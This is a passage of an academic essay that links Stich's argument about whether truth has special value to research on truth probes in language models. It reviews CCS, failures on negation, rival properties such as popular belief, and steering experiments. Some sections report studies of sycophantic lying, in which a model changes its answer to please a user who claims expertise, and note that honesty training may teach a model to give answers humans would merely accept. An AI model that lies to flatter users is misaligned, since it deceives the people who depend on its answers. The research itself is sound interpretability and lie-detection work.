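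Gilbert Harman distinguished two notions of truth. *Transcendent* truth applies to the beliefs of any thinker, so it depends on an interpretation function. *Immanent* truth applies only to sentences in a person's own language of thought. Maria's belief that it is raining is true by her immanent notion if it is raining, and she can say so without mentioning causal chains. Harman claimed that Stich's argument doesn't work against immanent truth.

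Stich replies that valuing immanent truth would make us reluctant to learn new concepts. He imagines the Genie offering a schoolboy the beliefs of leading scientists. The boy lacks the concept of valence, so he can't say in his own terms what would make "Hydrogen has a valence of +1" true. If he values only immanent truth, he should turn the offer down. This is a good objection to someone who values nothing else, but a boy who also wants to know how substances combine has a reason to accept. Once he has the concept, he can ask whether hydrogen has that valence.

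Harman also remarked that Stich's argument could be turned into an argument against caring whether our *desires* come true, but he left the reader to work out how. Stich says he tried and failed. On his reading, the Genie would offer to change our desires until the world satisfied them, and most people would refuse at once.

A version of the exercise that uses desires is harder to dismiss. Desires also have contents, which interpretation functions assign. Suppose Maria wants a drink of water. Her desire is satisfied if she drinks H₂O, and SATISFIED* if she drinks H₂O or XYZ. If the existence of TRUTH* shows that truth isn't special, then the existence of SATISFACTION* shows that getting what we want isn't special either. But Stich needs satisfaction to matter, because he proposes to judge ways of reasoning by whether they bring about what we value.

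This version also suggests why truth is useful. If Maria truly believes that a glass contains water and drinks from it, she satisfies her desire. If her belief is only TRUE*, the glass may contain XYZ, and drinking it will only SATISFY* her desire. Whichever function we use to say what people want, the truth-like property that generally helps them get it is the one belonging to the same function. So when we describe our goals in ordinary terms, truth is generally more useful than its rivals for achieving them.

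### Caring about the world

Miščević argues that Stich misdescribes what people care about when they care about truth. If a man wonders whether his belief that Mary loves him is true, he cares about Mary, not about a mapping from his brain states to propositions, even if a correct theory of truth mentions one. Similarly, a jogger can care about her health without caring about a biologist's technical list of what each organ should do.

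Miščević also imagines an inquirer who has no preference among interpretation functions. His formulas look like mathematical physics but are false of the physical world. He then learns of a function that interprets them as describing nineteenth-century German operas and makes most of them correct. He should be delighted if he cares only about having as many correct formulas as possible, but someone who wanted to know about physics would be no better off.

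The opera case shows that choosing a function is much like choosing a subject. A person who wants to know whether Thales drank H₂O or XYZ is asking a slightly different question from ours, and she too wants a true answer. *Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* similarly holds that the various truth predicates don't compete, because they all serve the goal of believing "p" only if p. The opera case isn't a direct objection to Stich, though, because his Genie offers to change our beliefs and leave their interpretation alone.

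Michael Bishop is one of the few philosophers who accept Stich's argument about the value of truth, but he still thinks we should judge ways of reasoning largely by the truth of the beliefs they produce. His reason is that people can't help valuing truth, so a standard that ignored this would be hard to follow. In *Replies to Critics*, Stich answers that Bishop has no evidence that we would still value truth once we understood what it is.

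### Finding out before acting

Stich had asked for an argument that truth is more useful than its rivals, and Loewer takes one from decision theory. He points out that a gamble can be good even if it loses, so Harry's death doesn't show that finding out when his plane left was a mistake. The best policy is the one that had the highest expected value.

Suppose an agent has to choose between several actions, and u(d) is the expected utility of action d. If she acts at once, she gets the largest of these values. If she first performs a test with possible outcomes e₁, e₂ and so on, she can choose the best action for each outcome. The test is therefore worth

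V = Σᵢ P(eᵢ) · max u(d | eᵢ) − max u(d),

where each maximum is taken over her possible actions. V is never negative, because she can always ignore the result, and it is positive if there is some chance that the result will lead her to a better choice.

In Loewer's first example, one action pays 10 if a statement S is true and nothing otherwise, and another pays 8 if S is false and nothing otherwise. The agent thinks S is 60% likely. If she acts at once, she chooses the first action and expects to get 6. If she first comes to believe the truth about S, she expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, so finding out is worth 3.2. If she instead comes to believe whichever of S and not-S has some rival property, and the false one always has it, she will choose the wrong action and get nothing, which is 6 less than she expects from acting at once.

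Loewer treats Harry's case in the same way, with simpler times. Harry's plane leaves at eight or at nine, and he thinks the two are equally likely. He gives the eight o'clock plane a 2% chance of crashing. Leaving home at seven is worth 10 to him, unless he boards a plane that crashes, which is worth 0. Leaving at eight is worth 11 if his plane goes at nine, and 8 if he misses it. He can expect at best 9.9 if he acts without finding out the departure time, and 10.4 if he learns it. The property that would have saved him requires him to believe the wrong time, and then he can expect only about 9. So Harry was right to check the timetable, even though it led to his death.

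A different property is better than truth here. A belief about the departure time is "true!" if acting on it would in fact give Harry the best result. However, the timetable is Harry's only source, and by looking for a true belief he has a 99% chance of getting a true! one as well. If a god gave him the true! belief directly, it would carry the same information as learning whether his plane was the eight o'clock one and would arrive safely. Loewer concludes that we should compare having a true! belief about the time with knowing the truth about that other question, and these are worth the same. In this case, having the property that looked better than truth amounts to knowing the answer to a more useful question. Labinaz similarly complains that Stich never explains how anyone could set out to form TRUE* beliefs.

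The argument has limits, some of which Loewer acknowledges. It assumes that the agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and it covers only truths that bear on a decision she faces. It also relies on her own probabilities. If the eight o'clock plane was very likely to crash and Harry didn't know this, finding out the time was objectively a bad policy. Loewer replies that experience strongly favours finding out, since doctors who run tests before treating patients get better results. Stich also complains that truth is not a natural kind. Loewer responds that money isn't one either, and that nobody concludes from this that money has no value.

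### Whether truth explains success

Even if seeking the truth helps us succeed, some other property of our beliefs might be responsible for the success. In *True Belief is not Instrumentally Valuable* (2010), Chase Wrenn uses Stich's idea to argue that some other property is always responsible.

The standard argument for the usefulness of truth begins with beliefs about means and ends, such as the belief that taking aspirin will relieve a headache. If the belief is true and you take aspirin, the headache will go away. Other true beliefs are useful because we use them to infer true beliefs about means and ends. Wrenn finds a gap in each step. If a prankster has filled the aspirin bottle with sugar pills, you can act on a true belief and still have the headache, because you never took any aspirin. People also make mistakes in reasoning, so they sometimes draw false conclusions from true premises.

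Wrenn calls a belief about means and ends *helpful* if acting on it would achieve the end, whether or not the belief is true. Other beliefs are helpful if the inferences we actually make from them would lead to helpful conclusions. Some interpretation function maps all the helpful beliefs to true propositions and all the rest to false ones, so helpfulness is one of Stich's truth-like properties. If you act on a belief about means and ends,

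P(success | the belief is true and helpful) = P(success | the belief is helpful) = 1.

Once we know that the belief is helpful, learning that it is also true doesn't change the probability of success. Helpfulness therefore *screens off* truth from success, and Wrenn infers that truth does not cause success. He compares truth to the colour of a hammer. If one company makes sturdy blue hammers and another makes fragile yellow ones, the blue hammers will drive nails better, but not because they are blue.

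The weakness in this argument is that helpfulness is defined by success. We could call a hammer *nail-ready* if using it would drive the nail. Once we know that a hammer is nail-ready, learning that it is sturdy doesn't change the probability that the nail goes in, so nail-readiness screens off sturdiness. But sturdiness still helps to drive nails. Wrenn responds to the objection that helpfulness is an artificial property by saying that truth is no less artificial, because our interpretation function is such a mixture. Even if this is correct, the hammer example shows that a property defined by its result can screen off a real cause. Wrenn doesn't claim that helpfulness explains success, or that we should pursue it instead of truth.

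A second argument is more persuasive. In *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth*, Wrenn adapts an example from the philosopher Philip Kitcher in which Ophelia has memorised a map of Elsinore and almost always gets where she wants to go. Suppose lightning destroys the part of her brain that stores the map, and an exact duplicate forms in its place by chance. The duplicate lacks the causal connection to Elsinore that, on causal theories, gave the original its content. Yet Ophelia still finds the cemetery, because her success depends on how the stored map guides her and how Elsinore is laid out, not on where the map came from.

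This supports part of Stich's case. If truth depends on causal history and success doesn't, then truth in that sense can't be what makes beliefs useful. But this argument doesn't count against a simpler notion of truth, on which Ophelia succeeds because things are where she thinks they are.

### Applying the argument to a language model

Stich's argument is about people, but we can test each of its premises on a model. Suppose a haulage firm uses a language model to plan routes, and the model goes into state s when it evaluates a lorry route over a certain bridge. One interpretation function maps s to the proposition that the bridge is safe for lorries. Another maps s to the proposition that the latest inspection report lists the bridge as safe for lorries. We can call s *true* if the bridge is safe for lorries and *report-true* if the report lists it as safe for them.

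The first two premises apply easily to language models. A model's beliefs, if it has any, are physical states that we can record, and we can map them to propositions in as many ways as we like. The fourth premise applies for the same reason. Researchers who train a probe must choose between such mappings when they decide whether to label a sentence by the state of the bridge or by the contents of the report.

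The third premise was that our intuitions single out one function, and Stich's case against it is stronger for language models than for people. People have interpreted one another for so long that we have at least a default way of doing it. We have no default way of interpreting activations, and a model doesn't share the biology and upbringing that make the default work for people. Stich argued in his reply to Harman that our function assigns no truth value to the states of minds too different from ours. If the parts of a mental state lack the right causal connections to the world, or combine in ways unlike the parts of our thoughts, the state is neither true nor false. He added that a mind with such states might still work extremely well. The route planner, for example, might predict delays using a pattern of activations that no sentence expresses.

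In *Replies to Critics*, Stich also gives a human example: Mrs T, an elderly woman with a degenerative brain disease who could still say that President McKinley was assassinated, but could not say whether assassinated people die. Stich held that we would no longer say she believed McKinley was assassinated, because she had lost too many of the related beliefs that we have. We might likewise hesitate to attribute a belief to a model that called the bridge safe but couldn't say what happens to a lorry when a bridge collapses. But models learn from human writing, and current ones can usually answer such questions, so our ordinary ways of interpreting people are still of some use here.

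The fifth premise, that we have our function by accident, is weaker for models, because developers choose how to train them. They can reward the route planner when its answers match the inspection reports, or when lorries arrive safely, and they can compare the two policies before choosing. Stich complained that people never assess their own interpretation function in this way, but a team that has made the comparison isn't just following tradition. Developers can actually accept the Genie's offer, since they can change how a model forms its beliefs.

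Researchers can also inspect the mechanism. If the planner keeps one state for the bridge and another for the report, as a model might for the tower and the guidebooks, it is less arbitrary to interpret the first state as being about the bridge. Stich could accept this and still ask why we should care more about the first state than the second.

Developers can also reward a model for being useful, and it may then acquire states that are helpful in Wrenn's sense but false, which Lycan thought natural selection could not produce. If drivers tend to underestimate their loads, for example, the planner might do best by storing every bridge's weight limit as two tonnes too low. Its routes would be safer, but an engineer who relied on the stored limits would get them all wrong. Bishop's defence of truth wouldn't apply to the planner, because a model has no attachment to truth unless its training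 produces one.

The conclusion of Stich's argument also changes, because we are now asking what the model's states are worth to us. Few people care for its own sake whether a route planner's activations are true, so we can grant the claim about intrinsic value. We can test whether true states would be more useful to us than report-true ones by treating the model's state as the result of a test, as Loewer does with experiments. In his first example, a perfect indicator of truth raised the expected payoff from 6 to 9.2. If we have only an indicator of a report's content, and the report is right 95% of the time whether S is true or false, acting on the indicator gives an expected payoff of 0.95 × 9.2 = 8.74. That is about 86% of the gain from a perfect indicator, so for routine decisions the rival property is almost as good as truth.

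The result is different if we consult the indicator only when we already doubt the report. If the report is right half the time in those cases, following it gives an expected payoff of 4.6, and we would do better to ignore it and take the 6. A clerk at the firm who has to tell the insurers what the report concluded would want the indicator to follow the report even when the report was wrong. Miščević would say that both the driver and the clerk want the truth, one about the bridge and the other about the report. That seems right, and it means that the existence of many truth-like properties gives neither of them a reason to stop caring about truth. But they have to decide what they want the model to be right about, and the driver's choice matters only if someone can find a state in the model that responds to the bridge when the report is mistaken.

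## Can probes tell truth from its near-rivals?

The haulage firm needs a state that depends on the bridge itself, even when the inspection report is wrong. It would probably train a probe on sentences that people have labelled true or false to find one. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that such a probe learns to predict the labels, which match the truth only if the labellers made no mistakes. They compare the probe to an image classifier that has seen cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier may have learned to detect grass rather than cows, in which case it will call a cow on a beach a camel.

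They list properties that a probe might detect instead of truth, including being:

- true and easy to verify online
- true and free of negation
- true or asserted in textbooks
- true or believed by most Westerners
- accepted by the scientific community
- believed by some particular person.

In their later paper, Herrmann and Levinstein add another near-rival, truth at some possible world w, such as one where Paris is in Italy.

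On a dataset of familiar facts, a rival such as popular belief can even fit the labels better than truth does. One widely used dataset contains the sentence "Humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste, and touch", although people also sense balance and temperature. If this sentence is labeled "true", a probe for popular belief will match the label where a probe for truth won't.

### Negated sentences

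In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on the activations of OPT 6.7b, a Meta model with 6.7 billion parameters, to tell true sentences from false ones such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat." Their 6,084 sentences covered animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five of these subjects and tested it on the sixth. The probes did well, which suggested that the model represented truth in the same way whatever the subject.

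Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, a 2023 model. Their probes classified 81–83% of the scientific facts correctly, but only 37–41% of negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". That is worse than guessing, as we would expect if the probes tracked association rather than truth.

The researchers then added the original scientific facts and 550 negated sentences about companies to the training data. The probes had now seen both the facts and examples of negation, but their accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53–60%. They had evidently learned something that coincided with truth only in sentences of a certain form.

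### A probe trained without labels

Labels cause much of this trouble, so one response is to do without them. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It relies on the fact that if a statement is clear-cut, either it or its negation is true, but not both. Burns and colleagues expected few other features in a language model to have this structure, so searching for it should find truth.

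The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?". For each question q, the researchers write one text x⁺ that answers "Yes" and another, x⁻, that answers "No", and record the model's activation at the end of each. They subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". This is meant to hide the obvious difference between the two groups, which is the last word. They then train a probe p, which outputs a number between 0 and 1, to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

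L(q) = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term penalises a probe if its values for "Yes" and "No" don't add up to 1. The second penalises it if both values are close to 0.5. Without the second term, a probe could achieve a perfect score by outputting 0.5 every time. To answer a question, the researchers average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), and take anything above 0.5 as "Yes". The loss doesn't determine whether high or low values stand for truth, so in their tests they chose whichever gave the higher accuracy.

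Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. In another test, Burns and colleagues began the prompt with several wrong answers to see whether the model would copy the pattern. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seemed to have found information in the model that its answers didn't reflect.

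Popular belief can have the same logical structure as truth. Suppose most people wrongly think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and that one probe tracks truth while another tracks what most people believe. The truth probe outputs 0.9 for Canberra and 0.1 for Sydney, and the popular-belief probe outputs the reverse.

| Question | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Popular-belief probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss for each |
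|---|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Is Rome in Spain? | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |

On the Sydney question, the truth probe's loss is [0.1 − (1 − 0.9)]² + 0.1² = 0.01, and the popular-belief probe's loss is [0.9 − (1 − 0.1)]² + 0.1² = 0.01. Both probes therefore have an average loss of 0.01, although the second gets the Sydney question wrong. Adding more questions that people commonly get wrong wouldn't distinguish the probes, because swapping p(x⁺) and p(x⁻) never changes the loss.

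The loss does penalize the popular-belief probe in some cases. Most people have no opinion on whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, so the probe would output 0.1 for both answers and have a loss of 0.65. But a model that tracks truth doesn't know the answer either. A probe that reflected this uncertainty would output 0.5 for both answers and have a loss of 0.25, while one that gave 0.9 to an answer chosen at random and 0.1 to the other would have a loss of only 0.01. As Levinstein and Herrmann observe, the second term of the loss pushes the probe towards extreme values whatever the model's degree of belief.

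### Why almost any feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss by following any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, not just popular belief. For example, h could be 1 if the question mentions a city and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the probe outputs p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q). The first term of the loss is then [h(q) − h(q)]² = 0. The second is also 0, because either h(q) or 1 − h(q) is 0. This probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, and its answer to every question is h(q).

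The construction by Farquhar and colleagues also fills a gap in an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann, who claimed that a property such as "true and commonly believed" passes the consistency test. They pointed out that the probability that x is both true and commonly believed and the probability that it isn't both must sum to 1. But the probe has to score the sentence "not x", which is different from denying that x is both true and commonly believed. If x is true and hardly anyone believes it, neither x nor "not x" is true and commonly believed, so a probe that tracked this property in both sentences would fail the test. Farquhar and colleagues' probe avoids this by assigning x⁻ the opposite of whatever it assigns x⁺.

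The theorem shows only that such probes exist. A simple linear probe might not be able to compute h, and even if one could, training might not find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters. They took positive and negative film reviews and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. With these words added, CCS and two other unsupervised methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews. Many of the CCS probes sorted the texts perfectly by the random word.

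The other experiments used a rival closer to belief. The researchers inserted a sentence saying whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of what the review said. In a subtler version, the probes had to identify the topic of a text. The prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't give her opinion of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes did well on other topics but gave Alice's answer when the text was about a company. The two other methods mostly gave the right answer.

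According to a footnote in the paper, when Alice's opinion was in the text, the probes may have detected only whether the word she used, "positive" or "negative", matched the word at the end. Word matching is therefore a rival explanation for the evidence that a probe tracks someone's opinion.

When Levinstein and Herrmann tried CCS on LLaMA 30b with simple sentences and their negations, the loss was close to zero but accuracy was only 50–57%. In two of the three layers they examined, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average score above 0.96 and negated sentences an average below 0.04. It had learned to detect "not", despite the subtraction step that was meant to hide it.

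Newer methods have similar trouble. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, gave Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong. When they added that a character agreed with one of the two, chosen at random, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Changing the tense of a solution lowered most methods' accuracy by less than two points. Almost every method sorted a set of political statements by political leaning, even when the prompt asked about factual correctness. One of the methods had learned from labelled sentences about which of two numbers is larger, so labels on an easy task didn't prevent the problem.

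These methods find whatever is most prominent in the model's activations, so they can also fail when the property we want isn't prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a poetry judge who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The method it tests does no better than guessing at finding this preference in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. An unsupervised search will find truth if truth happens to be the most prominent feature, but it succeeds because truth is prominent, not because truth is consistent.

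### Where negation stops being a problem

Labelled data at least lets researchers test a probe on sentences where truth and a rival property differ. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued that earlier probes had failed on negated sentences because of the language models, not the probes. They trained simple probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions in eight Llama models. Transfer failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B. It succeeded on four for Llama-3.1-8B, on five for Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six for the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions.

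In a control that replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, the probes' AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the separation between true and false sentences comes from the model's training and not from the probes. The standard for successful transfer was lenient, since any AUROC above 0.5 counted. But a probe that responded only to associated names would score below 0.5 on negated sentences, so the test is still evidence against that rival.

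Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that the result also depends on the layer. They trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, their main model. They trained the probes on affirmative sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia". By layer 4, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative sentences. Between layers 4 and 10, however, their AUROC on negated sentences was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly every true sentence below the false ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked both kinds of sentence well.

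Poulis and colleagues explain this by comparing two directions. One separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain "not", and the other reverses when "not" appears. At layer 7, the reversing direction accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the stable one for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that the stable direction accounted for more. A natural interpretation is that the early layers encode the association between "Paris" and "France", and later layers combine it with the "not".

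Llama-3.1-8B's failure on two topics may be due to the choice of layer as much as to the model's limited ability, because Bao and colleagues took its activations from layer 12, where the two directions were still evenly matched. The choice of layer can't explain the 2023 failures in the same way, because Levinstein and Herrmann used the last, fourth-last and eighth-last of 60 layers. The age of their model is a more likely explanation.

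### Counting and arithmetic

Some failures persist even in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used harder sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on sentences like this had an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which a model can judge by checking each city separately, scored just 0.57 on the longer lists. Similarly, probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on sums with two, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three.

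Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep track of intermediate results. For the longest sums, a simpler possibility is that the model hasn't worked out the answer by the end of the sentence. It would then have no belief about the sum for a probe to detect. Even a probe trained on three-operation sums reached only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the sum was correct. The researchers didn't check whether the model could judge these sums, so we can't tell whether the probe or the model failed.

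The easy sums provide some evidence that probes track something other than popular belief. Few people have an opinion about whether 37 + 15 = 52 until they work it out, so a probe could learn little about popular belief from such sentences. But at layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation sums scored 0.96 on average when tested on sentences about cities. It had presumably learned something that correct sums share with correct geography, which could be truth or what people would accept if they checked.

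The probe's direction also depends on the prompt. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact produced a direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. All four models tested were small, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may do better at counting and arithmetic.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

Cities and sums are a narrow diet. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on a much wider range of sentences, using mainly Llama-3.3-70B. They distinguished five kinds of truth:

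- Definitional: a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical: water boils at 100°C at sea level.
- Logical: if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C.
- Fictional: Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor.
- Ethical: it is wrong to do a certain thing.

A probe trained on any one of these five kinds of sentence worked well on the other four. This counts against rivals tied to one subject or one style of sentence, but it doesn't clearly favor truth over the remaining rivals. The sentence about Frodo carrying a ring to Mordor isn't literally true, and the labels for the ethical sentences reflect what people generally consider right or wrong. We could say that the model understands the Frodo sentence as being about the story, which would make it true. But "supported by the relevant texts and people" covers all five kinds without treating fiction as a special case. These results therefore support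 the written-record rival at least as well as they support truth.

The researchers also built two datasets of lies. For *sycophantic lying*, they asked the model a science question to get its normal answer. They then asked again, adding a message from a user who claimed to be an expert, such as a physics professor, and who favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. In the honest cases, the user favoured the model's original answer.

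For *expectation-inverted lying*, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and a true or false statement followed. The user now expected falsehoods, so the researchers counted the true statements as lies.

Probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored about 0.55 on these datasets, barely better than chance. In the sycophantic cases, this could be because the model represents such lies differently from false statements of fact, or because the professor had persuaded the model, in which case it believed its new answer and wasn't lying. Ying and colleagues treat the model's first answer as its true belief, which assumes that the professor didn't change that belief.

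The pattern was weaker before the models were trained as chatbots. At that stage, probes trained on four of the kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying for both the 8B and the 70B model. After the chatbot training, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.62. The researchers suggest this change may help explain why chatbots flatter users more than the models they are built from do.

When they trained one probe on all the datasets together, it performed well on each. They conclude that a general direction exists and that the narrower probes missed it. This is a reasonable description of the geometry, but it doesn't follow that the model has a single state that marks truth in all these cases.

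Suppose a model uses one axis to represent whether a simple factual statement is true, and a perpendicular axis to represent whether its answer to a user is sincere.

| Case | Activation | Score from a probe trained on facts | Score from a probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False fact | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Sincere answer | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Sycophantic answer | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

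The first probe reads only the first coordinate, so it can't distinguish a sincere answer from a sycophantic one. The second adds the two coordinates and classifies everything correctly, even though the two cases share nothing in the model by construction. A better test of whether a direction is general would be to leave one kind of lie out of the probe's training data and see whether the probe still detects it.

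"Paris is in France" counts as honest in an ordinary prompt, but as an expectation-inverted lie after the instruction to pretend to be dishonest. A probe that classifies both cases correctly has to respond to the instruction as well as to the geography. The sentence is true in both cases, so the probe can't be tracking whether it is true. It may be tracking something closer to whether the statement is what the situation calls for.

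Ying and colleagues also steered Llama-8B while it answered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they subtracted the log probability of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name, from that of the correct answer. Adding directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while adding a general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the correct answer became about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one in the first case and about 7% less likely in the second.

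These effects are small, and the steering didn't reliably change which answer the model preferred. The questions were also purely factual, but the general direction came partly from sycophancy data. The sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm, which supports the researchers' explanation that mixing the data caused the harm. Their result is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use a general representation of truth.

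### Which rivals survive

A more direct test of popular belief would use sentences that people once accepted and now reject. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) wrote such sentences for historical figures, including "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as these figures and scored the sentences on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. The outdated beliefs scored 0.43, while statements accepted then and still true scored 0.86. A probe that tracked what the character believed should have given both groups similar scores.

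The outdated beliefs still scored well above ordinary falsehoods. The role explains little of this, because the fine-tuning had raised their scores by only 0.05. The probe may respond partly to how often people have asserted something, or the model may be less certain that these sentences are false. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may track a related property, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

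Taken together, the studies exclude some rivals and leave others in place.

| Rival to truth | Sentences that separate it from truth | Result for probes trained on labelled facts |
|---|---|---|
| True and free of negation | Negated truths | Excluded for simple facts, in the middle layers of more capable models |
| Believed by a certain person | That person's mistakes | Excluded as a full explanation in the role-play test |
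| Believed by most people | Popular mistakes, unfamiliar sums | Some evidence against it |
| True and easy to verify | Truths that are hard to check | Mostly untested, because such labels are expensive |
| Supported by the written record | Cases where the whole record is wrong | Survives |
| Accepted by whoever labels the data | None in the dataset | Survives |
| True at a world that matches ours on everything anyone has checked | None that anyone could label | Survives |

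No labelled dataset can rule out the possibility that a probe tracks what labellers accept rather than what is true, because people label a sentence true only if they accept it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a similar risk in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A system trained to be honest may instead learn to give answers that humans would evaluate as true.

Researchers sometimes deliberately remove the sentences on which truth and the model's belief differ. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies a model's belief in much the same way as the MASK benchmark, and discards every question on which that belief is false. That makes sense in a study of whether probes can recover what a model knows, but the remaining data can't show whether a probe detects truth or the model's belief.

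Researchers could partly solve the labelling problem by waiting. Suppose they record a probe's scores for competing answers to open questions in geology, and geologists later change their minds about some of those questions. If the probe had already scored the later answers higher, it wasn't tracking what geologists accepted at the time. It could still have been tracking what they would accept once they had more evidence. No label could separate that from truth, because we would use the same evidence to write the label. A higher AUROC therefore can't show which of the two the probe tracks, though the model's training or internal mechanism might.

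The exclusions apply only to the models tested so far. The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters, and the Llama models behind the main recent results date from 2024, so they are far less capable than today's best. Bao and colleagues' results suggest that greater capability helps with negation. But size alone didn't solve the problem of sycophantic lying, since Ying and colleagues found much the same pattern in their 8B and 70B models.

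### Whether several truth directions support Stich

Ying and colleagues also looked for directions that work for only one kind of truth. They repeatedly trained a probe on all the data and removed its direction from the activations. After removing the directions that worked across many domains, they trained new probes on one domain at a time. These probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in most others. Some earlier researchers had concluded from such failures to transfer that models have several notions of truth, which sounds like Stich's claim that there are many truth-like properties.

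Finding separate directions for definitions and empirical facts is different from finding directions for Stich's properties, which can conflict on the same belief. If Thales drank only XYZ, the belief that he drank water is TRUE* but not true. The direction for definitions doesn't conflict with the one for empirical facts. It classifies claims about triangles correctly and is useless for claims about the boiling point of water. A model could record one property along several directions, just as a mercury thermometer in the garden and an electronic one in the oven both measure temperature. That would count against the uniformity of the model's representation, and it would leave open which property the directions represent.

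Stich's argument would still apply to a model with a single, perfectly general truth direction, because we could interpret the state of the route planner as *true* or as *report-true*.

The expectation-inverted sentences come closer to what Stich had in mind. When the user has asked for a falsehood, "Paris is in France" is true but isn't what the user asked for. If a model represents both whether a sentence is true and whether it is what the user asked for, a rival to truth exists in its activations and not only on a philosopher's list. But as with the driver and the clerk, people can have good reasons to care about either property, depending on what they want to know.

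This research could support one part of Stich's case, his argument that the causal chains behind our interpretation function have nothing in common except that we accept them all. If a general truth direction turned out to be just the sum of several directions that the model uses separately, they might be united by our habit of labelling them all "true". The steering results of Ying and colleagues are consistent with this, but a change of 0.07 in one small model is too little to establish it. A stronger test would be to find a direction using some subjects, then check whether a change along it alters the model's reasoning about a subject not used to find it.

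## Do interventions on a model's internals settle what it represents?

A probe can do well by reading information that the model never uses. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave language models sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and produces a symbol at each step. Someone who knew the process could calculate from the symbols how likely each hidden state was. A linear probe could read these probabilities accurately from the activations of OLMo-2-1B, a small open model. But even replacing the whole activation with one from another run didn't change the model's predictions accordingly.

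A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself. If an activation stored only the numbers 37 and 15, a complex enough probe could learn to add them, and we might wrongly conclude that the model had computed the sum. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) mentions this as a standard worry about probing.

Interventions, such as Marks and Tegmark's swap of "Toronto" for "Chicago", test whether the model itself uses the information.

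### Turning a false statement into a true one

In the same 2023 study, Marks and Tegmark steered models with a truth direction, θ, which they found using sentences about cities and applied to sentences about Spanish vocabulary. They showed LLaMA-2 models two worked examples followed by a statement such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'. This statement is:". They added θ to the model's activations at the end of the statement if it was false, and subtracted θ if it was true. They scaled θ so that, according to the probe, adding it would turn the average false statement into the average true one.

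They measured the model's answer by d, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". If d averages d⁺ for true statements, d⁻ for false ones, and d* for false ones after the push, the effect of the push is

(d* − d⁻) / (d⁺ − d⁻).

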